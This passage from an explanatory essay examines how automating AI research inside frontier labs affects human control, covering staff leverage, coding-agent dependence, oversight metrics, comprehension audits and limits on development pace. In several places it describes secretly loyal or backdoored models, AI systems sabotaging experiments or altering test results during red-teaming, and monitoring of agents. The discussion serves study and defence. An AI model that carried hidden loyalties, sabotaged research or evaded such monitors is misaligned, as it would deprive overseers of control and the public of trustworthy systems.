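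Outsiders could also take over part of the staff's role. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has proposed that independent experts work inside AI companies with the same access as employees, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). They could notice and report things that a smaller staff would miss. But they couldn't hold up a project by refusing to work on it, because the company doesn't rely on them for research. They would need the authority to stop it themselves, or a regulator with that authority who listened to them.

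### Systems loyal to one person

In a more serious version of the chief executive's plan, someone could train a model to serve one person's interests while it behaves normally with everyone else. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention backdoors and instructions inserted by insiders as ways to take over military AI. In an AI company, a secretly loyal model could also help build its successors and pass the loyalty on to them.

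The experiment with women's names and French answers makes this a little more plausible, because people who read the training data wouldn't have found the hidden rule. But it doesn't show that anyone has built a secretly loyal model, or that such a complicated trait would survive a company's normal training.

Better ways of making models do what their developers intend wouldn't necessarily prevent secret loyalties, because a secretly loyal model does what one of its developers intended. Researchers would have to test whose interests a model serves, for example by giving it the same decision many times and changing only who benefits. An honest company could run such tests routinely, but in a dishonest one the person behind the loyalty might also control the tests, and a small staff would include fewer people who could stop him.

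He could also be wrong that the model obeys him, and by getting rid of the researchers, he would lose the people best able to check. If it doesn't obey him, his attempt to take control could leave nobody in control.

### Headcount and spending

All of this assumes that companies will employ fewer researchers, and the usual figures on automation can't show whether they do. Anthropic counts lines of code merged per engineer, and OpenAI counts experiments per active experimenter. Both can rise whether the staff is growing or shrinking.

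*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has put off pre-training its next model until at least January to deal with safety and security concerns. According to UA.News, dozens of engineers who had been making models more capable have moved to compliance, safety and monitoring teams, and more than 100 other employees are to follow. For now, Anthropic is reassigning people, but if agents later let each person do far more, a company could cut staff or take on more work with the staff it has.

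Chan and colleagues recommend that companies track how many researchers they have, how they divide their compute among uses, and their capital share, which is the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as computing equipment, rather than labour. They think companies could track all three fairly easily, and that outsiders could begin by estimating headcount and compute use from public sources.

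OpenAI's figures for daily AI use allow a very rough estimate of how much of the cost of a researcher's work goes to agents. The median researcher uses $600 a day, or $150,000 over a year of 250 working days, and a researcher at the 90th percentile uses $7,000 a day, or $1.75 million a year. If each researcher also cost the company $500,000 a year (an invented figure), agents would make up 23% of the combined cost at the median and 78% at the 90th percentile. The true shares could be very different, because the AI use is valued at list prices and the figures leave out the chips that run experiments.

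A rising capital share would suggest that the staff as a whole are losing bargaining power, but a few people whom the company can't replace could keep theirs. If only three engineers understand how to restart a failed training run, they could stop the next model by leaving, however much the company spends on chips.

### Models that only their developers can use

Control could also become concentrated in fewer companies, because developers can use their best models before anyone else. Anthropic's chart of merged code marks the start of internal access to Mythos Preview separately from the model's release. Developers also use some models for important work without releasing them. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, Anthropic disclosed on 30 November that unreleased Claude models had helped develop an algorithm related to lattice-based cryptography,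 the basis of two major encryption standards.

Mink argues in *OpenAI's research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage* that this early access, combined with large budgets, could give leading companies a growing advantage. The developer has time to work out how to use a new model for research, can afford to run it all day, and may use the results to improve the next one. Even after release, its staff have more practice with the model than anyone else. Mink acknowledges that OpenAI's report does not measure a lead over rivals or show how much research each dollar buys.

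The head start could be small. Suppose a company uses a new model for two months before its rivals can. The new model makes research 1.5 times as fast as it would be without AI, and the rivals' older model makes it 1.3 times as fast. In two months the company does 3 months' worth of research and the rivals do 2.6, so the company pulls ahead by about 12 days. The gain would be larger if the new model were much better than the old one, and rivals with good unreleased models of their own might not fall behind at all. The advantage compounds only if each head start makes the next one bigger.

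Anthropic is experimenting with a limit on this advantage. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model for research that makes future models more capable, Business Standard reports. In the example, the wait would reduce the company's gain from about 12 days to 9. Anthropic set the rule itself, so rivals don't have to follow it and Anthropic can presumably drop it.

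Safety measures can increase AI companies' advantage. Companies release some models to only a few customers at first, often because a wider release could help criminals. Until then, the developer keeps a powerful tool largely to itself. Running agents safely is also expensive. OpenAI estimated that monitoring its agents takes about 20% as much computing as the agents themselves use, though this varies a lot with the type of work. At that rate, a researcher who uses $7,000 worth of AI a day needs another $1,400 worth of monitoring. A university group would find this hard to afford and might run its agents with less monitoring.

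### Relying on a few coding agents

Most software companies don't build their own coding agents, so they depend on the companies that do. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) tries to measure this dependence using public GitHub activity. Up to late August, it credited 136.1 million commits and pull requests to 22 agents. Claude Code accounted for 77% of them, and the top three agents (Claude Code, Cursor and Replit Agent) accounted for 91%.

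These percentages mix commits and pull requests, because Claude Code usually signs its commits, while Codex doesn't and is counted only through its pull requests. Amplifying's counts of pull requests alone give very different shares.

| Public activity counted | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| All credited commits and pull requests | 77% | 4% |
| All pull requests opened by the main agents | 32% | 39% |
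| Pull requests by six agents in one week of August 2026 | 63% | 21% |

None of these figures is a market share. The data leave out private code and most of the work people do in Cursor's editor. GitHub's Copilot looks small in them despite having 4.7 million paying users. Still, on each measure a few agents account for most of the visible work.

The leading coding agent can change quickly. In September 2025, Codex opened about 82,000 pull requests a week and Claude Code 7,700. Customers evidently don't have to stay with one agent for long, at least for public work. But while they use an agent, they depend on its supplier. Of 13 agents with published profiles for business customers, only three can run on the customer's own servers or in its private cloud.

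OpenAI's plan to stop supplying models to Cursor, a code editor whose users can choose between models from several developers, shows how a supplier might use this power. SpaceX, Elon Musk's company, agreed in June 2026 to buy the firm that makes Cursor for $60 billion in shares and completed the purchase in August, as Shah and Kalia (2026) reported for Reuters. On 28 August, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November and would not provide new ones, including Astra.

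OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) explains that the company decided to stop supplying models to Cursor because it couldn't be confident SpaceX would respect its terms of service, as Musk's companies had broken contracts before. The contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership, and OpenAI gave the longest notice it could, 76 days. But OpenAI also makes Codex, which competes with Cursor. IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) concludes that the decision turned access to models into "a competitive instrument", though Cursor's users could still have connected to OpenAI's models through their own accounts. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) points out that European rules on switching cloud providers would have been little help,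 because they protect only customers who choose to leave a provider.

OpenAI never cut off access. It extended the deadline in November, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX that includes Astra, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). Cursor is now called Grok Build. The agreement includes stronger protections governing how people may use the models and their output, but the companies have given few details.

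OpenAI hasn't explained why it changed its mind. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* repeats guesses from the news site TechCrunch, including that OpenAI wants more revenue before it goes public. SpaceX may also hope to sell OpenAI space in its data centres, and Anthropic reportedly already pays it $1.25 billion a month for such space. If that is right, even the leading developers depend on a competitor for some of their compute, and that competitor could put pressure on them too.

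A supplier can therefore threaten to take a tool away from many programmers, but the threat may not last. The threat matters more for smaller AI companies than for OpenAI or Anthropic, which build their own agents. A small company that does its research with Claude Code or Codex relies on a competitor for its main tool. If the competitor withdrew it, the company might have to switch agents in the middle of a project.

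### Open models, rivals and small teams

There are good reasons to doubt that one company will end up with a monopoly. Several companies have models close to the best, and Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed models by about four months. Coding agents also let small teams build what once took large ones. Anthropic writes that a 100-person company can increasingly do the work of a 1,000-person one.

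But these are mostly reasons to expect competition between companies, and have much less to do with who is in charge inside each one. An open model elsewhere does little to help the engineer who is asked to hide a loyalty in the next model. Customers could switch to the open model once they learned about the loyalty, but someone inside the company would probably have to tell them. Outside researchers can examine an open model's weights, but not those of the closed model that the company uses for its own research.

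The productivity gain that helps small teams also reduces the power of staff at large companies. If 100 people can do what used to take 1,000, more groups can afford to build AI, but the head of a 1,000-person company could also manage without 900 of its employees. Unhappy researchers can leave for a competitor, but that puts pressure on their employer only while it still needs them.

Open models might also fall further behind if AI research speeds up inside the leading companies. The four-month gap is measured in calendar time, and if a company's research ran ten times as fast as today, it would make 40 months' worth of today's progress in those four months. Open developers might speed up too by using better agents, but they would need enough compute to run them.

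Competition between companies can make it harder for each one to keep control of its own AI development. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September and says this put it at a competitive disadvantage. It now wants common standards, so that companies that take longer to test and secure their systems don't lose out to faster ones. A company with no close rivals could pause with less risk of falling behind, but if its leaders chose not to, its customers and researchers would have no comparable company to move to.

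## Rules and checks meant to keep people in control

Common standards could keep careful companies from losing ground to careless ones, but proposals differ on what those standards should require. Some deal with AI-written code directly, by counting the faults that reviewers miss or questioning the engineers who approved the work. Others would limit how fast companies develop new models, whether people or AI write the code. A company can start counting missed faults immediately on its own, but a limit on pace works well only if its rivals, and probably several governments, accept it too.

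### Measuring the gap

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research. Some, such as a company's headcount or how it divides its computing power, show how much work AI does. Five others come closer to measuring whether people are keeping up.

The most direct check is a retrospective review of defects. A company takes a random sample of AI-generated work, including pull requests, analyses of experiments and training-run monitoring logs. For each item, it records who reviewed it and how, what defects turned up, when they were found and how serious they were.

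Suppose a company samples 1,000 pull requests, of which people read 400 and AI reviewers alone checked the other 600. After six months, the company has found defects in 12 of the 400 and 18 of the 600, or 3% of each. Despite the equal rates, human review may have prevented many problems, because people probably picked the riskier changes to read. The typical defect was also found after four days where a person had read the code, compared with 50 days where nobody had, and by then the company had trained a model using the defective code.

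A retrospective counts only the defects that somebody finds. The filter that dropped the dosing pages, for example, would have counted as a change without defects until someone tested the model on doses. Chan and colleagues add that existing checks may catch human errors better than AI errors.

To test its oversight, a company can tell an AI system to sabotage an experiment, hide a backdoor or alter test results in a copy of its research environment, then count how often its usual checks catch the attempt. Chan and colleagues call this oversight red-teaming. Because the company knows how many attempts there were, it can work out the share it missed. The test doesn't measure how often AI systems would try this unprompted, and the copy of the environment may not be realistic enough.

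Companies could also count real attempts by AI systems to subvert their research, noting how staff found each one and whether the system seemed to be pursuing a goal or to have misunderstood its instructions. The count could rise because attempts became more common or because monitoring improved.

Two further metrics concern who makes decisions. Whenever leaders approve a large training run or a release, staff would record whether AI proposed the options, wrote the memo or made a recommendation that people adopted almost unchanged. The company would also list what agents may do without a person's approval, such as changing production code or starting a training run. This list is fairly easy to compile, since the company has to set these permissions anyway, but it shows only the official policy. If the policy requires a person to approve every training run, but the staff records show that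 people nearly always accept the AI's recommendation unchanged, the approval may be a formality.

Companies publish little of this information. Anthropic and OpenAI report how much work their agents do, how often they succeed and how often people step in. Both have described individual incidents. Anthropic has also tested its automated reviewer on past bugs, which is similar to one small part of a retrospective. Bodkin and colleagues reviewed the two companies' figures and found none that measures whether staff understand the work. Neither company has said at what level of any of its figures it would slow down.

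OpenAI thinks the law should require companies like itself to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. That would help, but most of the metrics for this progress measure automation only after it has happened. They could also be a poor guide to how close a company is to a big change. Chan and colleagues describe a company that has automated almost everything except choosing the direction of research. Automating that last task would barely change the metrics, but progress might then speed up dramatically.

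Companies are least willing to share some of the most useful figures. Chan and colleagues suggest reporting these to governments confidentially, possibly combined into industry-wide totals. Such totals would protect trade secrets, but they could easily hide one company whose oversight was getting much worse than the others'.

### Making people explain what they approved

A defect rate doesn't show whether anyone understands the code. In a 2026 position paper, Lin and others argued that oversight stops being meaningful when human understanding falls below a minimum level. They proposed regular tests that people take without AI help, and called for institutions to take corrective action. Bodkin and colleagues adopt the idea but point out that Lin's team didn't specify how to apply it at a leading AI company or set out an audit that can halt work when people fail. The comprehension audit that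 Bodkin's team proposes is meant to do both.

An independent auditor picks a "contribution", meaning a piece of work with a single purpose, such as an experiment, a new dataset or a change to the training method. A contribution may span hundreds of commits and many pull requests, so a team can't avoid scrutiny by splitting the work into small pieces. The auditor studies the code and records without telling the team. Then, at short notice, the auditor questions the people who directed the work and accepted its results, even if agents did nearly all of it.

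The meeting lasts up to about 90 minutes and resembles the oral defence of a thesis. The team has to explain what the work does, why they designed it that way, how it can fail and what they changed during development. They may use AI to find and display a file, but not to produce answers. Different members can explain different parts, as long as the team can explain every important one. They don't have to explain why the trained model behaves as it does, because the whole field understands that poorly.

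The auditor tries to establish what people understood when they approved the work, so notice of the meeting is short enough to make it difficult to study for it at the last minute.

The engineer and the colleague in the data-filter example could have explained their twelve lines of code, but neither could have told the auditor what else the filter removed. The auditor could fail them for that, because the proposed grading rules allow a fail for a serious gap in explaining how code behaves in unusual cases. But under the same rules, errors of scientific judgment aren't failures of understanding, so another auditor might decide that the two understood their filter and only misjudged its effects.

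If the team fails, even because of a single critical gap, the company must stop releasing anything that depends on the work, including for internal use, until the team shows the auditor that it has closed the gap. The team can appeal, but the restrictions stay in place during the appeal. After repeated failures, the unit loses its authority to release anything and the company must withdraw the affected releases. The company may not discipline the individuals or mark them down in performance reviews, since people who fear for their jobs have more reason to bluff.

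Auditors can't question everyone about everything, so they take a sample. If a share *f* of all contributions would fail, and auditors pick *n* of them at random, then

chance of finding at least one failure = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

With a failure rate of 25% and 17 audits in a quarter, the chance of seeing at least one failure is 1 − 0.75¹⁷, or about 99%. A lower failure rate is much easier to miss.

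| Contributions that would fail | Chance that 17 audits find at least one | Audits needed for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 99% | 17 |
| 10% | 83% | 44 |
| 5% | 58% | 90 |

The formula also holds only if auditors recognise every failure. If they recognised only half, 17 audits at a 25% failure rate would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one. The company also can't estimate its failure rate precisely from one failure, because a single failure in 17 audits is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to almost 30%.

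Audits would also catch few individual faults. In a company that produces 2,000 contributions a quarter, 17 random audits have less than a 1% chance of including the one with the bad filter. Bodkin and colleagues designed the audits to reveal a general loss of understanding, and they want auditors to choose some contributions because of warning signs, such as a drop in the time people spend inspecting an agent's output.

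No AI company has yet piloted the audits. Bodkin and colleagues propose a three-month trial of 22 audits, in which the auditors could not stop any work. The trial would take two outside auditors about 1,000 hours and the company's staff about 150, not counting the time needed to give the auditors access and train them. If nobody failed, it would be hard to know whether the staff understood their work or the auditors asked the wrong questions. The proposal's two worked examples don't help much with this, because they are fictional cases that Claude Fable generated and the researchers edited.

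Other industries test people this way. Operators of American nuclear power plants, for example, have to pass licensing examinations. But engineers have an established theory of how a reactor works, and AI researchers have no such theory for their models, so an audit can cover only the work around the model.

The audits would also slow development, and the delay would be hard to justify if AI reviewers turned out to catch nearly every fault on their own.

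It may also be difficult to keep the auditors independent. Few organisations have the expertise to audit a leading AI company, and those that do have only a handful of potential clients and mostly depend on their cooperation. An auditor who stops a major release might not be given access again. Bodkin and colleagues therefore want the law eventually to require audits by accredited outsiders. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, but neither promise includes testing what the staff understand.

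### Limits on self-improvement and on pace

The 2024 red line from the International Dialogues on AI Safety bars AI systems from improving themselves without human approval, but it is hard to apply to AI-written code. It barely affects today's coding agents if read narrowly, because they don't change their own weights, but a broad reading would cover every fix an agent makes to a training program. A researcher in Field's interviews, quoted by Bodkin and colleagues, described the general problem: "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger it was meant to prevent.

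A limit on the pace of AI development can be set without defining self-improvement. One reason for such a limit comes from Chan, Winter and colleagues' paper on intelligence explosions. If research runs ten times as fast, far more progress happens during a two-month safety check. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up, though he doesn't want to halt training. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his view that spending even an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger.

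Amodei's plan has three steps, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. First, AI companies would let outside evaluators work inside them permanently and examine the training process as well as finished models. Access to training matters here because AI-written code can shape the next model during that process. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei says some of this is legally difficult and needs government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, which he expects to be considerably harder.

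Anthropic committed to the first step, inviting evaluators in, and OpenAI promised to do the same, but this doesn't by itself slow anyone down. The steps that would slow development need other people's consent. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Donald Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's leader, Xi Jinping, called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips from China so that it can't overtake the United States during a slowdown. He may be right that democratic countries won't slow down without this restriction, but it gives China little reason to join.

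Elon Musk endorsed the plan but thought research itself was unlikely to slow. He suggested that companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public. That would protect people from criminals who might misuse a new model, but it would do nothing about automated research, because a company can use an unreleased model to write the code for the next one.

Anthropic says a credible pause would require several well-funded companies in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with a way for each to verify that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Anthropic cites the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as evidence that rivals can verify such promises, but acknowledges that the necessary methods and trust took decades to build. AI raises an extra problem because an inspector who counted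 chips wouldn't know whether they were serving customers or running coding agents that work on the next model.

A national limit would be simpler to enforce. In August 2026, Eli Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published tentative proposals for the United States. Bodkin and colleagues mention two: a cap on the computing power that companies may use for research into more capable models, and a compulsory delay before they may use a new model for AI research. The delay addresses the feedback loop directly, because the company's agents would have to keep running on the older model until the delay ended. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait is a milder version of this delay.

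How much a cap would slow research depends on the same disputed quantities as the intelligence explosion. In Ho and Whitfill's formula, where compute counts for two thirds of research effort, halving the compute would cut research effort by about 37%. A company would need four times as much labour to make up for it. It might manage that if agents supplied the labour and didn't count towards the cap.

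A fixed cap would also become less strict as software improves. If software becomes three times as efficient each year, the permitted chips will do three times as much work a year later, so regulators would have to keep lowering the cap to keep it equally strict. They would also have to decide which experiments count as capabilities research. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably is useful for safety but also makes the model more capable.

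### What happened when OpenAI slowed down

OpenAI's response to the attack on Hugging Face shows that a company can slow its own AI development if it chooses to. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI shut down the service that ran code for its training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and its largest planned run was still on hold in mid-August. The computing power used for reinforcement learning fell sharply. OpenAI wrote that the new security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

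On 7 August, early evidence suggested that Astra might have critical abilities in cyberattacks, so OpenAI restricted work on the model to more secure environments. Within a week, Astra-class models had 59.2% fewer chips in the training work that OpenAI analysed, while other models had 17.2% more, offsetting about 85% of the loss.

These percentages imply that, of every 100 chips, about 25 were initially used for Astra-class models and about 75 for others. A week later, the figures were about 10 and 87, so the total had fallen by only 2 or 3%.

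OpenAI wanted to contain one model, and the restriction reduced the use of that model. It would have done little to slow AI research, because the chips moved to other work. The broader shutdown in July reduced total use for a while. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* calls the August result a measurement of what a restriction achieves inside a company "that wanted it to work". A company that resented the rule would presumably look harder for ways around it.

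However, the August figures cover only one week of reinforcement learning and measure chip use rather than discoveries. Researchers may learn less about the next model from experiments on older ones, so research could have slowed more than the total suggests. Between 20 July and 6 August, most of the computing power for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models went to runs that mainly tested new safety and security measures. OpenAI concludes that discussions of the pace of AI should also cover how companies use the computing power that a restriction frees. A rule could, for example, reserve it for testing.

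OpenAI also now expects its staff to pause an activity if they are unsure whether a serious alert is a false alarm. Small detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every word fragment and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators. If these report a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false before they are expected to pause the activity. In June, before this rule, on-call staff saw no need to stop a test after an alert. Staff will still have to judge within half an hour what a very large number of agents have been doing, mostly from other AI systems' reports.

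### Law and company policy

Many rules for AI apply when a company releases a model, which is too late to affect how the company used it for research. The OpenAI model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was never meant for release. In June 2026, Amodei published a policy essay along with Anthropic's proposal for a law on testing frontier models. According to Outlook India, Anthropic supports giving governments the authority to intervene in the deployment of dangerous systems. Amadori, of the campaign group ControlAI, objected that governments need to restrict the development of powerful AI worldwide, not its deployment.

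California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act covers AI models that companies use internally. Chan and colleagues quote a clause that requires each large developer to describe how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks from "the internal use of its frontier models", including the risk that a model gets around oversight. A large developer therefore has to explain how it handles agents that work on its own training code, but the clause doesn't set a minimum amount of human review.

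The European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that human overseers can understand the systems' abilities and limits. Bodkin and colleagues note that the Act doesn't specify how much overseers must understand. The high-risk label is reserved for uses such as hiring, credit and policing, so an agent that edits a training script wouldn't normally qualify. The Act also requires some developers to disclose how much computing power they use for training, which helps outsiders follow the scale of the work but not who directs it.

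New York's RAISE Act (effective 1 January 2027), Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, and the European code of practice for general-purpose AI all add to the safety procedures that companies must follow. Bodkin and colleagues cite all three as signs that companies are getting used to outside requirements. But they know of no published legal or voluntary system of checks on leading AI companies that makes further development depend on proof that the responsible people understand what they are building.

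Existing standards leave the same gap. Anthropic and OpenAI both hold certificates covering model development under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The certifiers check that management processes exist, but they don't check what the staff know. American bank regulators have some of the most mature rules for checking the models that a business relies on, but the 2026 revision of those rules excludes generative and agentic AI because it is "novel and rapidly evolving".

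The companies' own safety frameworks address automated research more directly. In these documents, each company says which abilities would make a model dangerous and what precautions it would then take. As Chan and colleagues described them in early 2026, the three leading companies' frameworks define the danger differently.

| Company | What the framework treats as significant |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI that compresses two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one |
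| OpenAI | AI that helps as much as giving every researcher an excellent mid-career research engineer, compared with 2024 |
| Google DeepMind | AI that could significantly accelerate AI development, for which it recommends high security |

Anthropic's definition is based on the result, so the company could automate nearly all its coding without reaching the threshold. OpenAI's definition is based on how much help researchers get, which a company can judge earlier but less precisely. OpenAI's automated research intern sounds close to meeting that definition, although an intern that needs well-defined tasks may be less useful than an experienced engineer. Neither definition covers whether people can still follow the work. People at a company could lose the ability to do so well before it reached Anthropic's threshold, as in the slow route to losing control.

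Companies also judge for themselves whether they have reached these thresholds, and they can change the thresholds. METR thought Anthropic's July models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold, while Anthropic believed they hadn't. OpenAI said in August that it would revise its framework to cover training as well as release. That seems to be an improvement, but it shows that OpenAI could also change the framework if it no longer wanted to follow it.

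Since October 2026, the debate has moved towards legislation. In November, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for AI laws in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and described steps Anthropic was already taking towards them. He argues that the risk depends heavily on how carefully developers train a model and whether they are willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong. Anthropic has also postponed pre-training its next model until at least January.

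thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, explains that Amodei regards his five principles as a minimum and opposes broad pre-emption, in which a federal law would override stricter state ones. One of the five is a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. But thezvi thinks that even Anthropic's best practices are "woefully inadequate", and that by racing to build superintelligence in order to set a good example, the company encourages others to race as well.

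A legal limit on the pace of AI development would also need a reliable way to measure that pace. Even with access to Anthropic's internal data, METR found that much of the evidence on the company's pace could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. A regulator would face the same uncertainty, and a company close to the limit would have a strong incentive to prefer the lower estimate.
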